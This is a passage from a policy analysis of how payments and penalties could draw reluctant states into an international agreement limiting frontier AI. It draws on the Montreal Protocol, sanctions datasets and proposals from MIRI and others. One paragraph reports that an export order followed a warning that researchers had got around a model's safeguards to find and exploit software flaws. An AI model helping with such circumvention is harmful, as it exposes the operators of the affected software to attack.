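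They also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups of players voted on whether to link trade to contributions to a common good. In some groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone. In others, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups under the first rule tried the link more often, but it failed more often and they did worse overall than groups under the second. The experiment used simple payoffs, and its players had no voters or exporters to answer to, but it suggests that a sender should line up enough partners before it announces a penalty.

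### Trade agreements that mention the Protocol

Members have amended the treaty several times to add chemicals, and a member that has not ratified an amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals it covers. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced older refrigerants and do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Its ban on trade with outsiders starts in 2033. The WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* says the amendment has made the rules on non-members important again, after a period in which every country had ratified the treaty and all its earlier amendments.

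Some governments have added a second penalty by writing ozone commitments into ordinary trade agreements. In *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023) studied 265 regional trade agreements signed after 1987 and found 44 that required members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the Protocol.

The study examined how quickly countries ratified four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999. Countries in a trade agreement were 36–45% more likely to ratify the 1990 amendment in a given year, and an ozone clause was associated with a further 22–30% increase. The estimates for the other three amendments were also positive but varied much more.

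The study then compared each country's consumption in the three years before it signed a trade agreement with the three years after. Most countries were already using less than the Protocol allowed. After they signed an agreement without an ozone clause, they used some of the remaining allowance, and their CFC consumption rose by about 980 tonnes on average relative to the target, whereas consumption fell after they signed an agreement with a clause. Clauses enforceable through the trade agreement's dispute procedure worked no better than the others, perhaps because so few countries were breaking the limits.

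The results suggest that ozone clauses led countries to ratify sooner, but a government that was becoming more concerned about the environment might have both accepted a clause and ratified sooner. The study left out the original Protocol because most countries had joined it before the first such clauses appeared in 1994, so its results reveal little about why they joined. The clauses also did nothing to stop countries from switching to HFCs, which the Protocol did not yet control.

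### Other explanations for the treaty's success

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to an unusually easy problem. The danger of skin cancer was simple to explain, scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes existed, and the benefits of acting exceeded the costs for most countries. Some influential states would have gained even if they had acted alone.

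The argument about substitutes is only partly right. DuPont, a major American CFC producer, had stopped looking for most CFC substitutes in the early 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when governments were negotiating the Protocol. That year an industry group said it saw no fully satisfactory alternatives for the foreseeable future. Many of the substitutes that followed cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so companies needed assurance that customers would have to buy them. The treaty provided it, and national taxes narrowed the price gap. By the mid-1990s the American tax had tripled the price of many ozone-depleting chemicals. Some replacements, especially in electronics, turned out to be cheaper than CFCs, which nobody had expected in 1987.

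Industry support better explains why the rich countries joined. American producers expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. ASML would get no such replacement market if it stopped selling chipmaking machines to China.

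It also helped that few governments had to agree at the start. The United States, the European Community and Japan accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 1986 consumption in the OECD's table of twenty large users. They had the money and the industries to develop alternatives, and their citizens wanted the ozone layer protected.

Poorer countries had less reason to join, since they cared less about ozone and owned few of the companies that would sell the substitutes. Most joined after 1990, when the fund existed and the trade ban was taking effect. The OECD thinks it is impossible to separate the two influences. Still, India and China had demanded the money and joined soon after they got it, while South Korea joined despite expecting to lose money. The fund probably mattered more for India and China, and the ban more for South Korea.

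### Smuggling in the 1990s

Once rich countries stopped making CFCs for their own use, people began to smuggle them in. The OECD reported an estimate that 20,000 tonnes were smuggled each year. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods.

Much of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from drivers. About 90% of American cars had air conditioning, and converting an old unit to a new chemical cost $200 to $800. A garage could refill it with smuggled CFCs instead, charge the customer less and still make up to $2,000 on each canister. Large industrial users mostly avoided smuggled gas because it was often impure and they did not want trouble with the tax authorities.

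CFCs were easy to obtain because developing countries could still make them legally and Russia kept making them after its deadline. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled ones, which the treaty did not restrict, or declared that a shipment was only passing through the United States and then sold it there. The ten-year grace period that helped attract poorer countries therefore also gave smugglers a source of CFCs, and the tax that sped up the switch to substitutes made smuggling more profitable.

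In 1997 the members agreed that every country must license its imports and exports of the chemicals, so that officials could compare the two sets of records. They rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system. DeSombre expected the black market to shrink anyway as old cars were scrapped.

Russia's CFC plants were a larger problem. When a member breaks the Protocol's limits, a committee first offers advice and help, then may issue a caution. Only as a last resort can the members suspend a country's rights, including its right to trade in the chemicals, and Lundberg and colleagues found that this had never happened as of 2022. Russia changed course mainly because foreign donors paid it to close its plants, which it did in 2000, though the threat of trade restrictions also contributed.

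### The hidden CFC-11 in eastern China

By 2010 the last developing countries were due to stop making CFCs, and reported production was close to zero. But in 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Old refrigerators and foam still leaked the gas, but not enough to explain the change. Someone was probably making about 13,000 more tonnes of CFC-11 a year than before.

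The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam manufacturers in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had also recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from China. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby ran weather models backwards to estimate where the gas had come from. The team found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

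China inspected its foam industry, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 its emissions had fallen back to about their level before 2013, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. The other members had not suspended China or cut its funding. Suspension would have been expensive for them too, because China is a major supplier of refrigerants. The timing suggests that exposure was enough to make the government enforce a ban it had already accepted and could by then carry out at little cost. It would have been harder to embarrass a government into stopping production it had ordered itself.

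China's official figures had shown nothing wrong, and the treaty had no inspectors to check them. Scientists detected the violation because CFC-11 escapes into the air and lasts for decades, whereas a smuggled AI chip leaves no such trace. Even so, the illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone reported it. Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions, but there were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

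## What large samples of sanctions cases show

Famous cases such as Iran, CoCom and the Montreal Protocol can mislead. Thirty years ago most political scientists thought that sanctions did not work, largely because they had studied long-running failures such as the American embargo on Cuba. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, point out that those cases had become prominent because the targets had not given way. Researchers have since collected hundreds of less famous cases. In most of them the sender wanted to change the conduct of the state it threatened, not to recruit that state against another, so only some of the findings apply to third countries.

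### Success rates from 4% to 56%

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A 9, the lowest successful score, means that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that was partly achieved. A sender that got everything it wanted, but mainly by military force, might score 4 × 2 = 8 and count as a failure.

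*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined the 40 cases that an earlier edition of that collection counted as successes, and accepted five. Pape argued that direct or indirect force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Of the rest, Pape found no evidence that the target had made the concession in eight, classed six as something other than economic sanctions, and judged three unclear.

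The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES) also covers threats that the sender never carried out. These make up 567 of its 1,412 cases (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014, *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*). The Global Sanctions Data Base is larger and more recent but records no threats. Its fourth release gives a separate outcome for each aim the sender announced (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*).

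| Dataset | Period | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 1914–2000 | 204 | Goal at least partly achieved, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 1914–1990 | 115 | Political concession won by economic pressure without force | 4% |
| TIES, strict count | 1945–2005 | 1,412 | Target gives way at least partly | 27% |
| TIES, generous count | 1945–2005 | 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gives way or negotiates a settlement | 56% |
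| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1950–2023 | 1,547 | Total or partial success, judged from official statements | About 40% for human-rights aims |

The two TIES figures come from the same data, but the higher one counts negotiated settlements as successes and excludes 388 cases that were ongoing or whose outcome the researchers could not determine. The success rate in the Global Sanctions Data Base also depends on whether ongoing cases are counted. About 40% of its 455 human-rights cases succeeded and roughly another 40% were still in force, so the success rate among those that had ended was about two-thirds. The database relies heavily on what senders announced, and a government that wants to drop an old sanction has some reason to say it worked.

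The datasets also contain different kinds of dispute. Nearly half of the TIES cases are purely about trade. Pape excluded trade disputes because a concession on tariffs is weak evidence of whether a state would change its security policy. Counting rules also affect the totals. When the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court to make them exempt Americans from prosecution, TIES recorded 71 separate cases, one for each country. That campaign is one of the few in these samples that resemble recruiting third countries to a policy.

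Success rates for each type of goal are more useful to a government weighing a particular demand than any overall rate. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, but in 21% to 31% of cases with more ambitious ones.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

A count of imposed sanctions leaves out the states that gave in to the threat alone, which researchers call a selection effect. If a country threatens 100 others with sanctions, 60 give in at once, and 8 of the remaining 40 give in after being sanctioned, the imposed sanctions worked in 20% of cases, but the whole policy, including the threats, worked in 68%.

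The penalties on the 32 states that never yielded may still have been worth imposing. If the sender had not penalized them, fewer than 60 states would probably yield to its next threat. Felbermayr and colleagues think this helps explain why governments keep using sanctions even though they fail so often.

The effect is much smaller in the TIES data than in this example. If settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, imposed sanctions succeeded in 314 of 845 cases, or 37%. Adding the threats raises the rate to 576 of 1,412, or 41%. Of the threats, 262 succeeded, but many others lapsed and count as failures. The jump to 56% therefore comes mostly from leaving out the unknown outcomes.

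TIES records only explicit threats, however. Felbermayr and colleagues suggest that unspoken threats might be even more effective, and Miller's nuclear study supports this, but no general dataset can count the governments that gave in before anyone threatened them openly. The published rates therefore probably understate how often credible threats work, by an unknown amount.

### Friends give way more often than rivals

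Drezner found that targets concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the sender. This may be because a concession would weaken the target in the next dispute, and it may also be because conceding would give the target a reputation for yielding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target loses 5 by conceding and 7 by refusing. A friendly state concedes. A rival expects three more disputes, and expects to lose another 1 in each if it concedes now. It would lose 8 in total by conceding, so it refuses.

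The sender could try to close that gap with a payment of 2. But a rival can spend the money on weapons, so the sender might lose 4 in total, counting the harm to its own security. Senders are therefore often most reluctant to pay the states that most need a payment. In later work on inducements, Drezner argued that governments seldom pay their adversaries for this reason, and that inducements are more common between democracies or within international institutions.

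Hufbauer and colleagues' figures fit this account. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where prior relations were cordial, 33% where they were neutral and 19% where they were hostile. Seven of the nine successes against hostile states also involved military force or the threat of it. Friendly states usually also have more trade and aid to lose, so fear of future conflict may not explain the whole difference. For modest goals, however, sanctions worked best against neutral states, and Hufbauer and colleagues found only limited support for the overall pattern in their fuller statistical tests.

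On these figures, Washington has much better prospects with the Netherlands than with China, though repeated demands could damage those prospects. Hufbauer and colleagues warn countries imposing sanctions to value the alliance as much as the target does.

### Which states help a sanctioned party

The political scientist Bryan Early distinguishes two ways that other countries help a sanctioned state. Some governments, which researchers call "black knights", give it aid for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba. Other countries undercut the sanctions through trade, mostly because their firms see a profit. According to Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when the target had a black knight, and less than six when it did not. Aid from a black knight can prolong a dispute, but a black knight also has more time to appear when a dispute is long.

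Early found that the traders are often allies of the sender. An ally's firms can profit from the restricted trade while its government relies on the alliance to protect it from punishment, because the sender does not want to lose a base or a partner over re-exports. One of Early's main examples is the UAE, which hosted American forces while traders in Dubai supplied Iran.

The sanctions on Russia provide some support. Timofeev (2025), in *U.S. Enforcement of Economic Sanctions*, counted 976 companies that the United States put under secondary sanctions over Russia between February 2022 and January 2025. China had the most, with 283, and the UAE had 125. But 118 were in Turkey, a NATO member, and at least 149 were in countries that had themselves sanctioned Russia, including 66 in Cyprus. The count includes only companies Washington chose to punish, so it is an imperfect guide to who was trading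 with Russia.

About 60% of the companies had no website, which suggests that their owners created many of them for this trade. None was a large multinational. Timofeev, who works at Russian institutions, infers that the threat of sanctions deters big companies. That is plausible, but the US government may also have avoided punishing some of them, as it did with large Chinese banks.

Researchers disagree about how well pressure on third countries works. Hufbauer and colleagues wrote in 2007 that Congress's attempts to coerce allies over Iran and Libya were extremely costly and had "never been effective". Five years later, Iran's Asian customers cut their oil purchases under this kind of pressure, so that conclusion was too broad. A more recent study by Early, which Felbermayr and colleagues cite, treats measures against third countries as one of the main determinants of success.

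Evidence is mixed on whether sanctions reduce the target's trade with third countries. Research by Kwon and others, described by Felbermayr and colleagues, found that they do on average. In Cuba's case, this did more damage than the loss of direct trade with the United States. But Yalcin and colleagues estimate that after 2021 it became cheaper for Russia to trade with China, India and Turkey, even after allowing for the normal shift of trade away from the sanctioning countries. Their data end in 2023, just as President Biden signed the order threatening foreign banks, so their estimates don't capture the effect of that threat.

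### Coalitions and international institutions

In TIES, sanctions by several states succeeded 51% of the time under the strict definition, compared with 31% for sanctions by one state. A coalition leaves the target fewer places to buy and sell. But coalitions may also form more readily against weak or widely disliked targets that would have given way anyway, so the 20-point gap does not measure the effect of adding members.

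Hufbauer and colleagues found that international cooperation made little difference when the goal of sanctions was modest. For major goals, such as the surrender of territory, cooperation was far more common in successes than in failures. Restricting advanced AI is a major goal, and other suppliers can defeat the restriction, so allies should matter more than in the average case.

PoliSciData's *Institutions and Severe Costs Predict Sanctions Success at All Stages* summarises an analysis of TIES in which the involvement of an international institution predicted success for both threats and imposed sanctions. Martin argues that institutions help because they make it embarrassing for the leading state to back down. Drezner put more weight on what happens after a coalition forms, when members are tempted to resume trade. An institution can help hold them to what they agreed. The two accounts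 are compatible, but both depend on an institution that members take seriously, which a non-binding declaration like Pax Silica may not provide.

EU sanctions bound every member state, but Yalcin and colleagues found that members' trade with Russia fell by different amounts. The relative drop was largest for Sweden, the Czech Republic and Poland, and smallest for Malta, Estonia and Latvia. Lax enforcement may explain part of the difference, but so may the goods each country sold, transit trade, and extra national measures such as Poland's ban on Russian coal.

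### The evidence on inducements is much thinner

There is no comparable dataset of inducements. TIES records an inducement in only about 3% of cases, and its coders looked for one only where the sender had also imposed sanctions. Morgan and colleagues warn against using the data to test inducements in general. Hufbauer and colleagues recommend combining rewards with penalties when the goal is ambitious, and cite the promise to lift sanctions on Libya. They give no success rate for rewards.

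A success rate for inducements would be hard to calculate. When an offer fails, there is usually no payment to record, and the governments may never reveal that they discussed one. Counting payments would therefore make inducements look too successful, the opposite of the bias in counts of imposed sanctions. Many payments also look like ordinary aid or trade agreements.

The best quantitative evidence on payments is indirect. In 2006 the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it took a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The seats rotate, so a sudden change in the country's needs is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that governments pay for influence, but not that the payments changed votes. Felbermayr and colleagues also report that trade between senders and third countries becomes cheaper after sanctions begin.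 One possible interpretation, they suggest, is that senders may be offering better terms to keep those countries away from the target.

Theory also offers an argument for inducements. *The Geometry of Inconvenience and Perverse Equilibria in Trade Networks* (Coopman, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model of trade and finds that secondary sanctions can backfire if they isolate intermediary countries from one another and from the world economy, because isolation creates new opportunities for profit. Offering those countries better trading options might work better. The result depends on a particular pattern of trade, and the paper does not test it on actual sanctions.

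Overall, the statistics do not show whether a dollar spent on inducements brings in more states than a dollar's worth of threatened harm.

### How far the samples apply to AI

Few of these cases involve a technology that the target considers decisive for its security. The closest category in Hufbauer and colleagues' collection is sanctions meant to weaken a state's military. Nine of its 29 cases are counted as successes, but the category includes the two world wars, in which armies decided the outcome. Pape would classify the American chip controls as a "strategic embargo", which tries to deny an adversary particular goods rather than change its mind, and not as economic sanctions.

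Penalties that were large enough in past cases might also be too small to win support for AI restrictions. Leaving out Iraq, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, and failed ones 1.6%. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that what matters is this cost relative to what is at stake. A government that expects advanced AI to raise its growth for decades could lose far more than 3.3% by giving it up.

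The senders in these cases also had far larger economies than their targets, about 105 times as large in the median case. The American economy is more than twenty times the size of the Dutch one but only about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates. The samples are therefore a weak guide to pressing the Netherlands to restrict its exports, and a very poor one to pressing China to limit its own AI. The nuclear cases involved more similar demands, but South Korea and Taiwan gave in to a country that protected them, whereas China does not depend on the United States for its defence.

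## Proposals to bring reluctant states into an AI agreement

No government has yet used payments or penalties to get another to limit its AI development, but researchers have proposed several ways to do so. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking, until they can do so safely.

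A second proposal has the same aim but would start with "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Japan and India that have some influence over AI but cannot match the United States or China. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed making trade depend on a certificate showing that a country oversees its AI properly. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, considers guaranteeing countries access to the best American models in return for safety and security commitments.

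| Proposal | Who starts | What outsiders lose | What joiners gain | If a state keeps refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China | Chips, chipmaking machines and sales of AI services to members | Supervised use of chips, shared computing, help with costs | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
| Middle-power coalition | States with 20% of world output and 20% of world population | AI hardware and software, and sales of AI services to members | Trade with members, and company when others retaliate | Embargo, then economic isolation, with force in extreme cases |
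| Certification | Any group of importing countries | Sales of goods made with AI, and possibly chips | Normal trade | Continued exclusion |
| Assured access | The United States | Nothing they already have | Dependable access to the best models | No further penalty |

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

MIRI estimates that if only the United States stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The agreement's founders would therefore need other countries either to join or to lack the means to continue.

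The draft limits AI by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, although developers had already trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using existing AI, but members would have to move any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility.

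An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running continuously would perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily complete a banned run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

A country that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and members would ban its AI services. Members would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world, so that researchers could not escape the rules by moving abroad. MIRI expects the chip ban to hurt more over time, because chips wear out and become obsolete.

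Members could keep using chips under supervision. Article VII of a related draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents this as a positive incentive to join. But most countries can already buy chips, so by Baldwin's test the offer is largely a threat to take them away. MIRI also suggests some benefits that would be new, such as use of the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work and technical help for poorer members. The United States and China would pay for the regular budget, at least at first.

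Sales of chips to members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking machines would not. The reason, according to the commentary in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Article XII of the website's draft then allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and under what conditions it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

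Non-members, the most likely targets, would have made no such promise. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race but warns that firing missiles at a rival's data centre would risk nuclear escalation. A nuclear power would therefore have good reason to doubt the threat of such a strike, though a small state might well believe it.

Joining also has a political drawback. The United States and China would each hold a veto over the agreement's main decisions, and other members would get one only if the two founders admitted them to the governing council. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately, for up to thirty days. MIRI defends this arrangement because it reflects who has power over AI, and it keeps decisions quick. The Indian or French government might still count it as a large part of *c*, the cost of joining.

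### A coalition without either superpower

The middle-power proposal allows for a refusal by the United States and China to start an agreement. Its members would adopt a verification system like MIRI's, stop supplying AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict outsiders' AI services.

Penalties would increase with the danger of an outsider's actions, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would specify in advance what would trigger each penalty, and all members would apply it together. An outsider would therefore know what to expect, and would have to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition.

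The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of world economic output and 20% of world population. This threshold, like the Montreal Protocol's minimum number of ratifications, would make it safe for states to sign early.

Rich countries would find the population threshold harder to meet than the output threshold. Even the coalition that sanctioned Russia, which includes the United States, would fall short because it has only about 15% of the world's people. The EU and India together would just pass, with roughly a fifth of world output and nearly a quarter of the population. Without India, the coalition would need several other large developing countries, and the Stanford memo finds that AI debates in those countries seldom focus on catastrophic risks.

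The two thresholds also measure size, but much of the coalition's power over AI would come from a few suppliers of chipmaking machines, memory and chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. A coalition without them could meet both thresholds and still have little to withhold from an American or Chinese AI company.

One critic of the proposal objected that the United States could pressure members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early. There are signs that it would. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports on a draft letter in which the United States tells 35 countries that had signed Pax Silica or a related AI statement that they cannot also join China's AI framework. A coalition that imposed sanctions on American AI companies would surely provoke a stronger response. European governments, which would have to be at the centre of the coalition, did little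 to help their own companies when American sanctions drove those companies out of Iran and Cuba.

One of the proposal's authors accepted the objection and suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. These might restrain a government that hoped to profit by leaving. But if a government left because Washington had threatened it, the coalition would be punishing a country it wanted back. The author also argued that leaders must be deeply convinced of the danger, including the danger that their country would effectively lose its independence even if superintelligence went well. In the earlier notation, *a* would have to be large enough to outweigh almost any *r*. This answer is coherent, but it makes the proposal depend more on persuasion than on penalties.

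Forethought, a research organisation, gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks friendly democracies should help the United States against China and use its need for their help as leverage. This would avoid American retaliation, but it would leave these democracies relying on terms they had negotiated before the United States stopped needing their help. The Stanford memo notes that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its partners find other suppliers.

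### Certifying countries

The certification proposal of 2023 would allow AI development to continue. It would create an international organisation to certify countries, rather than companies, whose oversight of AI met a common standard. Members could then refuse goods made with the help of AI in uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips. A government could escape these penalties by improving its regulation.

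Goods made with AI would be even harder to detect than the goods made with CFCs covered by the ozone treaty's abandoned ban. AI leaves no trace in a shirt or a car part, and most goods may soon involve it. Customs officers would have to stop either nearly all goods from an uncertified country or almost none. Stopping nearly all of them would be a severe penalty, but importers in member states would resist it. A ban looks more workable for chips and AI services, where the buyer knows the supplier.

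### Access to models, offered and withdrawn

Countries that are content with cheaper, openly available models may still want the best American ones for a few demanding uses. The Stanford memo suggests that the United States could guarantee them access to those models in exchange for safety and security commitments. This would work best with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. The memo also notes that many governments worry more about jobs and dependence than about catastrophe, and do not currently see the United States as a reliable long-term partner.

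Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held the workshop behind the memo on 17 June 2026. Five days earlier, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered the American AI company Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to allies as well as rivals, and to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the company disabled both models. Americans lost access too, because the company could not block only foreigners at short notice.

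According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to find and exploit software flaws. The law firm considers the legal basis novel. The Commerce Department had previously advised that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would let the department control such access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

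On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the notice, in which Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

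The controls lasted 18 days and showed how strong a tool cutting off access could be, although they were not meant to make any country join anything. A model, unlike a delivered chip, can be withdrawn everywhere within hours. That also makes access risky to accept as payment. A country that built its tax office or cyber defences around an American model could lose it overnight because of a problem it had not caused. According to the Stanford memo, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch" rather than at what the models could do.

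The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished a framework for such models in August but declined to publish it, so foreign governments cannot read the conditions under which they might lose access again. For other states to value its guarantee, Washington would probably have to limit what the Commerce Department can do by letter, so that *q* depends less on one official's judgment.

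The guarantee is also valuable only to the extent that American models are better than the alternatives. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind. Few governments would make a large concession to avoid a seven-month lag in translation or office work, but they might make one to defend banks against the newest hacking tools.

### Three kinds of target

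The condition for joining gives very different results across states. The numbers below are invented. Every column except the last is for an agreement led by the United States and China. In the last column, one of them leads and the other is the target.

| | Small chip importer | Netherlands | Leading AI power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own benefit, *a* | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Expected inducement, *qI* | 2 | 2 | 0 |
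| Expected penalty, *pS* | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Total in favour of joining | 11 | 15 | 41 |
| Cost of joining, *c* | 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Expected retaliation, *r* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Joins | Joins | Stays out |

The **small importer** trains no advanced models, so it gives up little by promising not to. Its main cost is monitoring. MIRI thinks this cost could deter small countries and wants the founders to help pay it. If the small importer refused to join, it would lose its chips, and the two countries most able to punish it for joining both sponsor the agreement.

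A middle-power coalition would find the same country much harder to recruit. Suppose the coalition could threaten an expected loss of only 3, and the importer expected American or Chinese retaliation worth 5. The total in favour of joining would fall to 6, against costs of 8, so the importer would stay out.

The **Netherlands** would give up more under MIRI's draft than under the MATCH Act. ASML would also need approval for sales to member states, and governments would restrict or ban research into more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. ASML's business depends on selling better machines every few years, so the research limits would affect its future sales everywhere.

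The Dutch decision in this example depends on whether China joins. If China stayed out and the Dutch expected its retaliation to add 4 to their costs, the total would rise to 16 and the Netherlands would refuse. MIRI names the Netherlands among the countries whose participation matters most but does not list compensation for toolmakers as an incentive, though a Dutch government could reasonably ask for it.

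The **leading power** in the table sees a 30% chance that carrying on will give it a decisive advantage worth 200, so *c* is 60. It also sees a 5% chance of a disaster in which it would lose 500, so *a* is 25 if joining removes the danger. If its leaders come to believe the risk of disaster is 10%, *a* doubles to 50 and the total reaches 66, which exceeds *c*, so the state joins. To get the same result by threats alone, the other members would have to raise the expected penalty from 16 to more than 35.

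This works only if the leading power trusts its rival to stop as well. If it thinks a secret foreign programme would leave half the danger in place, its benefit falls back to 25 even at the higher estimate of risk. Inspections are therefore useful for building trust as well as for catching cheats, because without them a government worried about the danger may still prefer to race.

Critics of the middle-power proposal doubt that economic pressure would sway the United States or China. They argue that if American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous losses for a chance at decisive advantage. A co-author replied that the proposal includes a right of self-defence for this reason, and that economic measures could at least slow the leaders down while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily. The co-author thus largely conceded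 the point about sanctions, and military deterrence brings back the danger of escalation between nuclear powers.

MIRI relies more on the leaders' own fear. It argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should make them stop, but accepts that neither government was worried enough to stop in mid-2025.

### What delay does to the penalty

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. Smugglers and legal sellers are spreading chips to more places. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips, as Chinese chipmakers did with ASML's machines. New methods may also let developers train one model across many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors watch.

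Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slow rate, the computing needed to train a given AI would fall from 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for a ban, to below 10²², its limit for monitoring, in a little over four years. At the fast rate, that would take just over 13 months. An outsider would then lose much less by being unable to buy chips, so *S* would shrink even if the agreement stayed the same. This is MIRI's main reason for restricting research as well as hardware.

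Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the limits of chip leverage are already visible. American controls restricted Chinese companies' computing power, but one of them, DeepSeek, still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, partly through better use of memory. This shows that a company can work around a shortage of chips, although DeepSeek might have done better with more of them.

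A dangerous model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Barnett adds that nobody can yet prove to other states that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Once such a model was circulating, withholding new chips from a country would do little to stop that country from running it.

Barnett recommends that governments keep chips in a few large data centres, let smaller buyers rent computing power over the internet, and sell chipmaking machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later. Many buyers would dislike these steps because they would preserve the sender's leverage. The countries in the Stanford memo want more control over their own AI because they fear that somebody else will switch it off.

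Waiting could help if a frightening event made leaders more willing to agree. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could lead to lasting international rules if governments have treaty texts ready beforehand. MIRI also thinks a near miss might create the political will. But the event that persuades leaders could come after chips and methods have spread too far, and Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance where that point lies. Drafting texts and counting chips now would be useful in either case.

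### Leaving the agreement

Governments will be more willing to join if they know how the restrictions would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looked at eight earlier treaties and treaty systems on weapons and the environment. None set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, though they generally had rules for members that wanted to leave.

For AI, the same paper recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out when it is safe to raise the limit on training. A simple expiry date would be easier to verify, but if companies expected governments to let the agreement lapse, they could spend its last years preparing to race on the day it ended.

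The paper also recommends letting a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest-built large AI data centre took to construct. If an outsider began to build one, a member could leave and resume its own work before the outsider overtook it.

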